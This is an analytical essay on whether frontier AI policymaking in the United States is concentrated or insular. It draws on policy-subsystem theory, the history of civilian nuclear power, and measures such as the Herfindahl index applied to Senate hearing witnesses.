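# Concentration and insularity in frontier AI policymaking

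## What the frontier AI policy subsystem is

Frontier AI policy is the laws, agreements and government practices that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. A fairly regular set of people works on it: company executives and lobbyists, officials who test models or write rules, interested legislators, and researchers who advise them. Together they form a policy subsystem, which is political scientists' term for the people and organisations that regularly take part in making policy on one subject, such as farming or nuclear power. Subsystems differ in how many of their members hold real influence and in how much outsiders can affect what they do, and both are open to dispute for frontier AI.

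### From iron triangle to issue network

*Policy Subsystems* reproduces Christopher Weible's 2005 definition, which bounds a subsystem by its subject and territory. Weible includes interest groups, scientists and officials from all levels of government among its members. Subsystems can overlap and nest inside one another, so AI policymaking in California can form its own subsystem and still share members with the federal one.

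The most closed form is the iron triangle, a durable alliance between a congressional committee, a government agency and the industry they both deal with. Committee members pass laws that favour the industry, the agency carries out those laws and gets a bigger budget, and the industry helps fund the members' election campaigns. A policy monopoly is also near the closed end, but it need not consist of these three groups. It is a subsystem that a few participants control, supported by a widely accepted, favourable idea of the subject and by rules that keep others out.

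The issue network, at the open end, is a large, loose and changing set of participants with no group in stable control. The political scientist Hugh Heclo introduced the term because he thought his colleagues were missing most of what went on around the iron triangles they looked for. Heclo (1978), in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, called the iron triangle "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". Scholars had based it on early studies of agriculture, water and public works. On abortion, consumer protection or energy, he argued, it was almost impossible to identify the dominant actors. People moved in and out constantly, and many cared more about ideas than material gain. Anyone who followed a policy problem closely and tried to act on it could take part, whether a resident at a local planning hearing or a professor whom the White House phoned for a quick opinion.

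In Heclo's account, members of an issue network share knowledge of a subject, whereas the wider public shares only attention to it. Members need not share beliefs or act together. Two people who have argued for years about how to test AI models, and who know each other's arguments well, belong to the same issue network.

Most real cases fall between the two ends. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011) adapts a scheme by David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes to compare the two ends on four points: how many groups take part, how often and how seriously officials consult them, how stable the contacts are, and how far the participants agree on what the problem is. By 1981, American policymaking had moved some way towards the open end, though *Iron Triangles, Woolly Corporatism and Elastic Nets* (Jordan 1981) also describes limits to the fragmentation. Heclo himself thought it foolish to suppose that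 networks had replaced the older closed groups. Cairney adds that a closed group can survive inside an open network, where many people debate the subject while a few make the decisions. A long list of participants is therefore weak evidence that a subsystem is open.

### What makes AI "frontier"

The frontier has no fixed technical boundary because it moves with each generation of models. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) used the term for models that are complex and promising but dangerous because their capabilities are unknown. That definition would be hard to use in a law, since a model would leave the category as people learned what it could do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 instead uses a quantity that developers can calculate, and covers those who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.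 Roughly, frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A company can work at or near the frontier and still have no regular part in making the policy that affects it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Kimi K3, a model released by the Chinese developer Moonshot, performed competitively with some of the world's leading systems. The Trump administration was by then exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models, but the article does not describe Moonshot as taking part in making that policy.

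AI policy did not always have a subsystem of its own. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) covers American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI had no settled coalitions and no obvious institutional home. Legislators dealt with it inside existing subsystems, such as those for insurance pricing or automated vehicles. Advocates could attach an AI bill to whichever subsystem offered the easiest politics, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. Their evidence is a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2 per cent of the 7,355 legislators contacted replied, and the laws mostly concerned particular uses of AI, so the findings apply only loosely to frontier developers. In their account, lobbying later grew more coordinated and the parties began to divide as AI policy became a domain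 in its own right, a pattern that is easier to recognise at the federal level.

The subsystem's boundaries are still hard to define because frontier models raise questions about cybersecurity, trade with China, employment and the siting of data centres, which already had their own officials and lobbies. McGee and Jones (2019) argue in *Reconceptualizing the Policy Subsystem* that issues increasingly cross the boundaries between subsystems, and that studying one subsystem at a time is becoming less adequate.

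### Who takes part

Developers lobby governments and negotiate testing agreements with them. Together with their investors, they also finance election campaigns, but they do not all support the same policies. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates), favours light federal regulation. Its funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Its rival Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight and is partly funded by Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Meta has its own super PAC, which *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes as partly an effort to counter state regulation.

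Presidents create and close White House offices as their priorities change. David Sacks served for a time as AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for a policy coordinator. In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows an executive order that tells the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, which puts the deadline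 at the start of February 2027.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The meeting that iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) covered in December was between government officials and the companies, who discussed how the companies would carry out a voluntary accord on their own safety controls. Neither Trump's statement nor this one meeting shows whether the other groups were heard or had any influence.

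Congress holds hearings, writes statutes and decides whether federal law should override state law (preemption). Two legislative attempts at preemption had failed by the spring of 2026 (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A few members specialise in AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has pressed for a law to make the government's AI testing centre permanent. House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025 to build expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and other stakeholders. State legislatures, meanwhile, have had their busiest sessions yet for AI governance proposals, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan).

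The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and changed its priorities, according to SSTI, which follows American innovation policy. NIST has since used a newer name in the heading of *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but CAISI remains the familiar one. The commerce secretary designated the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on frontier AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before the companies deploy them, under agreements that NIST announced.

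A body can have less influence than such a formal position suggests. The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director in the spring of 2026 after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant, but NDTV noted that CAISI was absent.

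Other governments have comparable bodies with different powers. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models and publishes research but does not regulate. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

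The remaining participants mainly provide analysis and advice, or fund it. Think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write reports, and philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) pay for some of that work. Academics testify and sit on advisory panels, and they can have considerable influence. In the state debates that Jacobson and colleagues studied, advocates sought out academics because both parties found them credible.

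### Concentration, insularity and market share

Concentration is the degree to which a few participants hold the influence over policy. Insularity is the degree to which participants deal only with each other, so that outsiders or outside information have little effect. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, the head teacher of a village school may make every decision, but hold an open meeting each month and change the timetable when parents object. Influence in that school is concentrated, but the school is not insular. A choir can be insular even if its eighty singers have one vote each, because they may plan concerts entirely among themselves and never ask why the audience is shrinking.

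The distinction affects how one would address either problem. If the government invited forty more think tanks to advise on AI, and all forty got their funding and assumptions from the same few sources, concentration might fall without any change in insularity. Insularity can also decline without anyone intending it. The 1995 book chapter *A portfolio theory of policy subsystems* criticizes the iron-triangle literature for neglecting this possibility. It argues that new claimants and new issues can open a closed subsystem from outside, and that shifting alliances or a loss of consensus can open it from within. The contest between Leading the Future and Public First is at least a disagreement within the subsystem, since developers or their executives help fund both sides.

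Market concentration is a separate concept: the share of an industry's sales, or in this case its computing power and technical capability, that a few firms hold. It can have little to do with political influence. Agricultural policy was one of the original models for the iron triangle, even though farming has very many producers and none dominates the market. A handful of companies sold most of America's cigarettes, but tobacco is among the examples Cairney repeats of closed policy communities that broke up or changed radically.

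The frontier AI market is concentrated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a small number of firms build these systems and that they tend to lead the industry in capability, market share and resources. It considers the small number an advantage for regulators, because a government can monitor a few firms without a large and immediate increase in staff and expertise. But the same firms also have more money to resist rules they dislike. We can't tell from market share alone which effect is stronger.

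### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: A US Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about rules for AI.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order that creates a Justice Department task force to target state AI laws, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report.
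- March 2026: The White House publishes a framework for a federal standard that, as Hayden explains, would preempt state AI regulation.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring.
- September and October 2026: Six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force five days later.
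- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the US midterm elections, the most expensive in the country's history according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

This background raises three questions. Is influence over frontier AI policy concentrated among a few actors? If so, what keeps it concentrated? And can public perception of AI's risks change that?

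## How closed policy subsystems form and break open

Policy on a subject can stay almost the same for decades and then change direction within a few years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a single theory to explain both the stability and the sudden change in the article "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems" (1991) and the book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, after the theory in evolutionary biology that species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. In politics, a few specialists manage a subject with little interference for long periods (the equilibrium), which are interrupted by short periods when outsiders break in (the punctuations).

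The formation and breakup of closed policy subsystems depend on policy images and venues. A policy image is the common understanding of a subject, combining factual beliefs with a favourable or unfavourable tone. A venue is a body with authority to decide on the subject, such as a congressional committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. A closed subsystem, or policy monopoly, lasts as long as its members control the relevant venue and most people accept the image that supports them.

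### How a monopoly forms

A closed policy subsystem usually begins with enthusiasm. People come to believe that a new technology will solve a problem, and politicians create agencies, committees and subsidies to promote it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 book proposal, gives the example of pesticides. In 1957 officials at the US Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly all of the South from the air. Supporters expected pesticides to wipe out malaria and to end world hunger by raising food production.

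After the main decision, most politicians and voters turn to other subjects. The details fall to officials and industry specialists who already accept the favourable image. Baumgartner and Jones call this a Downsian mobilisation, after Anthony Downs, who in 1972 described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would cost and loses interest. Downs thought such brief attention rarely led to much change in policy. Baumgartner and Jones think it matters more, because the agencies that politicians create during the enthusiasm keep working long after public attention fades.

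From then on, negative feedback keeps the monopoly stable, meaning that changes set off reactions that cancel them. For example, if a local resident objects to a pesticide, officials can reply that the question is technical and that the resident lacks the training to judge it. Insiders who dislike a decision have reason to argue about it privately, since a public dispute would bring in more people and dilute their influence, as Cairney explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium*. A monopoly can also last simply because nobody else is paying attention, without the industry hold over officials that capture theory describes.

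That inattention arises because a government faces thousands of issues and its leaders can think about only a few at a time, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006). The government hands most issues to separate groups of specialists, who work on them simultaneously (parallel processing). The president and Congress as a whole take up high-profile issues one or a few at a time (serial processing). Specialists bargain with each other and make small adjustments. Large changes tend to come when an issue moves from the specialists to the leaders, who often see it differently.

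### How a monopoly breaks open

E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that people in a conflict also compete over who else gets involved. The winning side prefers to keep the dispute private, while the losing side has reason to bring in bystanders. Political scientists call the losers' strategy conflict expansion, and it is central to Baumgartner and Jones's account of how policy monopolies end.

Opponents of a policy monopoly can appeal to the public or take their case to another venue. These routes need different arguments, because the public tends to notice an issue only when it has a simple symbolic meaning, whereas a court or a committee may listen to a technical complaint that would bore most voters. Both routes work better with a new image of the issue. Critics rarely need to disprove the old image, because they can point to facts it leaves out. For example, a defender of pesticides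 may be right about crop yields and still lose the argument once legislators start asking about cancer.

In the pesticides case, two large insect eradication campaigns failed badly, and in 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop tainted with pesticide residue. Journalists and members of Congress began to pay attention to the damage pesticides did to health and the environment. By the late 1960s environmental groups had found support in Congress, the courts, and federal and state agencies. Each new venue made the critical view of pesticides more legitimate, which gave officials elsewhere a reason to get involved. This is positive feedback, in which a change, sometimes a modest one, makes further change in the same direction more likely.

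In their 1991 article, Baumgartner and Jones used "subsystem collapse" to mean changes in organisation that let interests unsympathetic to the industry intrude in critical ways. The passage, reproduced in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, adds that there are degrees of collapse. An industry can survive a collapse and even prosper afterwards, but it loses the power to decide who takes part. The new participants then often write their position into law by creating agencies or changing procedures, and these outlast public attention.

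Conflict expansion can also backfire. A group that loses among specialists may lose by more when the wider electorate gets involved. Baumgartner and colleagues cite studies by Virginie Guiraudon of immigration policy in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where wider electoral debate did not necessarily help immigrants. When immigrant-rights groups won cases in national courts, their opponents went to the European Union and weakened those victories.

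### A toy model

A small model shows how a steady process can look like a sudden one. It is only an illustration and does not come from Baumgartner and Jones. Let a(t) be the share of venues that are hostile to the monopoly at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

a(t+1) = a(t) + r·a(t)·(1 − a(t))

The product a(t)·(1 − a(t)) is largest when half the venues are hostile, because many hostile venues can then influence many friendly ones. The number r measures how strongly hostile venues influence friendly ones. With r = 1 and a starting share of 0.02, the hostile share grows as follows.

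| Step | Hostile share | Change from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

When r is 1, each step squares the friendly share of venues, taking it from 0.98 to 0.96, then 0.92, 0.85, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.27. The first three steps turn 13 per cent of venues hostile, and the next three turn another 58 per cent under the same rule. An observer at step three would find 85 per cent of venues still friendly and might reasonably think the monopoly safe.

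A negative r produces negative feedback. With r = −0.5 and the same starting point, the hostile share falls to about 0.01 and then 0.005, so the complaint dies out. In these terms, Baumgartner and Jones claim that a change of image can turn r from negative to positive.

The model also suggests why the timing of a collapse is hard to predict. Starting with a share of 0.01 instead of 0.02 delays every later stage by about one step, and an observer could hardly measure so small a difference. Baumgartner and colleagues write that they cannot foresee the timing or the outcome of punctuations. Real cases are messier than the model because venues are few and unequal and the monopoly's defenders fight back. With r = 1, the hostile share always ends close to 1, but many real campaigns get an issue onto Congress's agenda only for legislators to weaken the reform before the final vote.

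### Why most changes are tiny and a few are huge

If attention works as the theory claims, there should be a great many tiny policy changes, few moderate ones, and more very large ones than smooth adjustment would produce. Most of the time, specialists respond to complaints with small changes or none. Lawmaking procedures add friction, since an American bill has to pass both chambers and often needs more than a simple majority in the Senate. Pressure therefore builds until it overcomes the resistance, and the response then has to make up for years of delay.

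Researchers measure this with kurtosis. To calculate it, they raise each value's distance from the mean to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme values much more weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with higher kurtosis are called leptokurtic and typically have a tall, narrow peak and long tails.

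Suppose a government runs 100 programmes. If it raises half their budgets by 10 per cent and cuts the other half by 10 per cent, the kurtosis of the changes is 1. If it leaves 98 alone, doubles one and abolishes one, the kurtosis is 50. Two programmes produce that entire result, so a single data error can also raise the kurtosis greatly.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested the prediction on American federal budgets from 1947 to 2003. They divided spending into sixty categories and calculated the inflation-adjusted change in each one every year. The distribution of changes had the expected shape. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney reports about 3,300 observations, with a 4 per cent increase the most common. He estimates that a normal distribution would contain 15 to 20 outliers, whereas 75 of the actual changes were increases of more than 160 per cent.

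Federal spending on crime is one example of such a jump. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and spending doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not claim to know whether the press, the public or Congress moved first.

They also report that changes in newspaper coverage, hearings and new bills have lower kurtosis than changes in laws and budgets. This fits the theory well, because discussing a subject is easier than passing a law on it, and the extra friction at the later stages makes change more abrupt.

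The budget data are less useful as evidence about policy monopolies. Studies of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium found the same pattern, even though France has a much more centralised government than the United States. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that they needed a broader explanation, based on how any government handles information. Long tails are therefore evidence that attention is limited and procedures are slow, but they don't show whether a closed group controls a subject or whether a new image of the subject ended that control. Answering those questions takes case studies, and the one Baumgartner and Jones analysed most fully is nuclear power.

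### Civilian nuclear power in the United States

The nuclear monopoly began in 1946, when Congress created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the government's nuclear work and an eighteen-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes the committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress. It had exclusive jurisdiction over all nuclear bills, civilian and military, and saw secret data that other committees could not. The law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". From 1951, the AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee in advance, giving members a chance to block them. If the House and Senate passed different versions of a nuclear bill, committee members also negotiated the final version.

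Other members of Congress therefore usually faced one finished proposal on a subject that few of them understood. Congress had not planned to give the committee so much control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee grew into its role because of the personalities on it and the circumstances of the time.

Nuclear power's favourable image helped the subsystem form. Baumgartner and Jones write that by 1955 Americans believed nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. A 1954 law shifted the emphasis from weapons to civilian power, and once the programme was under way, the AEC, the committee and the companies that built the plants handled the details.

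Opposition grew from the late 1960s. Some nuclear scientists had doubts about safety, which undermined the idea that experts agreed. Local activists joined them, as did environmentalists, who were relatively new to the dispute. Hearings on plant licences gave critics a place to be heard, as did the AEC's 1972 hearings on reactor safety. One witness at the 1972 hearings was Daniel Ford, whom *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* portrays as a leader of the movement to reconsider nuclear power. Ford was in his twenties and had studied economics, and under the old arrangements he would have had no standing to question reactor engineers.

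To measure the change in image, Baumgartner and Jones coded magazine articles listed in the *Readers' Guide*, coverage in *The New York Times* and records of congressional hearings. Articles became more frequent and more critical, and in the 1970s negative ones began to outnumber positive ones. More committees held hearings on the subject, and these also became more critical. Both trends moved in the direction the theory predicts, but they do not show that press coverage caused the change in Congress, since legislators and journalists may have been reacting to the same scientists.

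Courts also required the Atomic Energy Commission to apply the 1969 National Environmental Policy Act to plants it had already licensed, and state and local governments used planning rules to delay construction. But Minnesota and its anti-nuclear allies lost an important decision, and the Monticello plant there was supplying electricity by 1972.

The monopoly was also weakening from within. Some members of the Joint Committee had begun to share the concerns about safety. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganised her staff without the committee's consent, which her predecessors had always sought. Outside critics said the AEC could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In the autumn of 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency. That October the House gave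 another committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear policy. House Democrats stripped the Joint Committee of its power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it on 5 August.

On 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, although the NRC says that no major release of dangerous radiation followed. Congress had abolished the AEC more than four years earlier and the Joint Committee nearly twenty months earlier, so the accident cannot explain either decision.

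The Three Mile Island accident still had large effects. *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) says that it led Congress and the NRC to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. The accident was a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem. The subsystem was already open when it happened, and we cannot know whether regulators in the closed subsystem of 1960 would have treated the same accident as a minor technical fault.

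### Did costs end the reactor orders?

An economist might accept this whole sequence and still doubt that images and venues decided the industry's fate. On this view, utilities stopped ordering because reactors had become a bad investment, and they would have stopped even if the public had strongly supported nuclear power. Construction costs rose far beyond early forecasts, while inflation, high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand made large projects harder to finance in the 1970s. Cairney dates the last new commissions to 1977, two years before the accident.

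The objection is weakest when applied to the institutional changes, because high construction costs do not explain why Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, or why it took nuclear bills away from one committee and gave them to several. Critics at the time complained about safety, waste, the spread of nuclear weapons and the committee's closeness to the industry. Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

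The cost explanation is much stronger for the plant orders themselves, but costs and politics were not independent. *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen, 1979) analysed plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major impact on licensing and construction costs. Cohen blamed the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could not settle how much risk society should accept, so opponents could raise the question again at each plant. If that is right, the widening conflict caused some of the rise in costs. The estimate may overstate the effect, since opponents may have concentrated on plants that would have been difficult and expensive anyway.

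Comparison with other countries doesn't show which explanation is right. Japan, France and West Germany had similar opposition movements, and their governments went on promoting nuclear power. This suggests that public hostility alone isn't enough to stop an industry, which is compatible with Baumgartner and Jones's theory that critics also need venues they can reach. But France also had a state-owned utility that could borrow and build on different terms from an American company, so the French case is compatible with the cost explanation too.

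The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that a policy monopoly can break open before any disaster. It is weaker evidence that the monopoly's collapse stopped construction, because costs would probably have reduced orders anyway. The new image of nuclear power also didn't last, and by 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project referred to broad public support for building more of it.

Baumgartner and Jones's study also has a selection problem, because several of the eight issues it covers are famous for having changed. Other cases fit less well. For example, American state tobacco policy between 1990 and 2003 did not show a punctuated pattern despite a large campaign against the industry, and tobacco companies benefited from the lack of change.

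### Two rival theories

The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, starts with people's beliefs. An advocacy coalition is a set of people from different organisations who share beliefs about a policy and act together over years. It may include legislators, officials, lobbyists, academics and journalists. Sabatier sorted their beliefs into three layers. Deep beliefs about human nature or the role of government hardly ever change. Beliefs about the policy itself, such as whether a technology needs strict regulation, change slowly, while beliefs about details such as reporting deadlines change fairly easily.

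The two theories therefore differ on who brings change. Under punctuated equilibrium, newcomers with a new image of the issue overwhelm the old participants. Under the coalition framework, the main opponents have usually been fighting for a decade or more, and a shock such as an accident or an election gives the weaker side its chance. A burst of attention should achieve little if the dominant coalition keeps its positions and its beliefs. The framework also allows for important change without publicity, because opponents who deal with each other for years can learn from experience and compromise. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that such learning may soften punctuations or prevent some of them.

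John Kingdon's multiple streams theory gives more weight to coincidence. In it, problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately. Experts may refine a proposal for years before anyone recognises a problem it could solve. Occasionally a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, briefly opening what Kingdon called a policy window. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to use the window to connect the three.

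A multiple streams analyst would therefore predict that public alarm won't change policy unless a workable proposal is ready, even when many venues have turned critical. Punctuated equilibrium puts less emphasis on preparation, because the newcomers bring new solutions with them. Kingdon's theory also doesn't require a monopoly, since a window can open in a subsystem that was never closed. A historian applying it to the end of the AEC would ask who had drafted the plan to separate regulation from promotion, and why 1974 was a good year to pass it. The three theories overlap considerably, and the same case can usually be described in terms of any of them.

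Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) used the coalition framework to study AI policy under President Biden, coding the beliefs, resources and strategies of two opposed coalitions. The "innovation regulationists" had a libertarian outlook and favoured minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The study concludes that the innovation regulationists steered policy towards limited regulation, which would explain why the United States passed so few binding rules even as the risks grew.

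The finding of two coalitions is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that everyone in the subsystem shared a single view. The conclusion about influence is harder to establish because most bills in Congress fail, so a coalition that wants no new law will often get that outcome without doing anything. Showing influence would require cases in which a rule was close to passing and the coalition's actions stopped it. Biden's four-year term is also too short to show that the coalitions are stable.

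In China, AI policy changed because the people in charge changed their beliefs, without outsiders having to defeat them. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) used Chinese news coverage from 2013 to 2023 to map who shared which beliefs about AI policy. Before 2017, companies and other non-governmental participants were important in forming the national AI plan, which focused on the domestic economy. Central and local governments then became more active, and the dominant coalition's aim shifted from upgrading Chinese industry to leading global AI governance in competition with the United States. However, the coverage may understate disagreement because the Chinese state supervises the press.

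### What to look for in AI

The theories suggest different observations for frontier AI. The table compares a policy monopoly, a contest between coalitions and an issue network.

| What to observe | Policy monopoly | Contest of coalitions | Issue network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where decisions happen | One or two venues, with the same few participants each time | Several venues, with the same opponents meeting in each | Different venues and participants from one decision to the next |
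| Public image of AI | One favourable image dominates hearings and press coverage | Two rival images, each with lasting sponsors | Many images that come and go |
| Alliances | Insiders rarely oppose each other in public | Members stay together across bills and elections | Allies on one bill are opponents on the next |
| Response to a serious incident | Insiders handle it as a technical matter and rules barely change | Each side uses the incident to support what it already believed | Attention jumps, and the outcome is hard to predict |
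| Signs of change | New committees, courts or agencies claim authority, and hearings turn critical | The weaker coalition gains key positions, or the two sides compromise | A few participants begin to win repeatedly |

Researchers could collect most of this the way Baumgartner and Jones did for nuclear power, by counting each committee's hearings, coding the tone of testimony and press coverage, and recording which venues have real authority over developers. They should also record who has access to information, because the Joint Committee's power rested partly on secrets that other legislators could not see. Knowledge about the most capable AI models might give developers or a testing agency a similar advantage.

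A policy monopoly can exist even when groups in the subsystem openly disagree. Suppose that Leading the Future and Public First, which are rivals on regulation, both accepted that only the developers have the expertise to judge whether a model is safe. There would be a monopoly on that question, and a researcher who only counted the arguments between the two groups would miss it. The researcher could look for it by checking which claims nobody in the subsystem disputes, and whether people outside it dispute them.

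Alliances are the hardest sign to interpret this early. Sabatier's framework covers periods of a decade or more, while much of the federal politics of frontier AI dates only from 2023. Two groups that have opposed each other through one or two elections may be lasting coalitions, or they may be temporary partnerships in an issue network that will break up when the next bill divides their members differently.

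## Who takes part, and how concentration and insularity are measured

Researchers can measure much of the difference between a policy monopoly and an issue network by counting witnesses, written comments, lobbyists and, where records exist, meetings. Two simple indices summarise these counts: the Herfindahl index, which economists use to describe markets, and the external-internal index, which social network researchers use to describe friendships and working relationships. Both need some care when applied to policymaking.

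### Two indices and an invented example

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each participant's percentage share of something, such as witness slots at hearings. In an invented example, if five participants have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the slots, the score is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If twenty participants have 5 per cent each, it is 20 × 25 = 500, and if one participant has every slot, it is 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of participants with equal shares that would produce the same score, which is about 4.4 for the group of five and 20 for the group of twenty.

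American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800. They chose that threshold with mergers and prices in mind, and there is no reason to think it is meaningful for a witness list.

The external-internal index measures insularity by comparing a group's contacts with outsiders (E) to the contacts among its own members (I). It equals (E − I)/(E + I), so it is −1 if members deal only with each other and +1 if they deal only with outsiders. A group with 10 outside and 40 inside contacts scores (10 − 40)/50 = −0.6.

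The two indices can disagree, as these invented groups of advisers show.

| Group | Share of witness slots | Herfindahl index | Outside contacts | Inside contacts | External-internal index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five advisers | 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent | 2,250 | 40 | 10 | +0.6 |
| Twenty advisers | 5 per cent each | 500 | 10 | 40 | −0.6 |

A government that replaced the five advisers with the twenty would reduce concentration and increase insularity.

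Both scores depend on choices the researcher makes before counting. For the Herfindahl index, the researcher must decide who counts as one participant. If ten of the twenty advisers all speak for the same trade association, they arguably form a single participant with 50 per cent of the slots. Counting them that way raises the score from 500 to 2,750, which is higher than the score for the group of five.

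The external-internal index is hard to interpret because it depends on the group's size relative to its field. If the twenty advisers belong to a field of 1,000 people and pick their contacts at random, nearly all their contacts will be outsiders, and the expected score is about +0.96. In a field of only 25 people, random contacts would give about −0.58, because there are just five outsiders to talk to. A score of −0.6 is therefore strong evidence of insularity in a large field but almost none in a tiny one.

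### Witnesses in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for a total of about 15 hours. Her appendix labels each witness by affiliation and by the interest they represented, which gives the following breakdown.

| Background | Witnesses | Examples |
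|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 8 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| Research, with ties to the technology industry | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| Media company or trade association | 3 | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
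| State government | 1 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire) |

The eight executives made up 38 per cent of the witnesses. Adding the three researchers with industry ties brings the industry's share to 52 per cent, and adding the two former insiders brings it to 62 per cent. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and at one point gives the count as ten of sixteen, which does not match her own list. The widest definition groups Saunders, who had left OpenAI's staff, and Toner, who had left its board, with Altman as industry voices, although both came to the Senate as critics.

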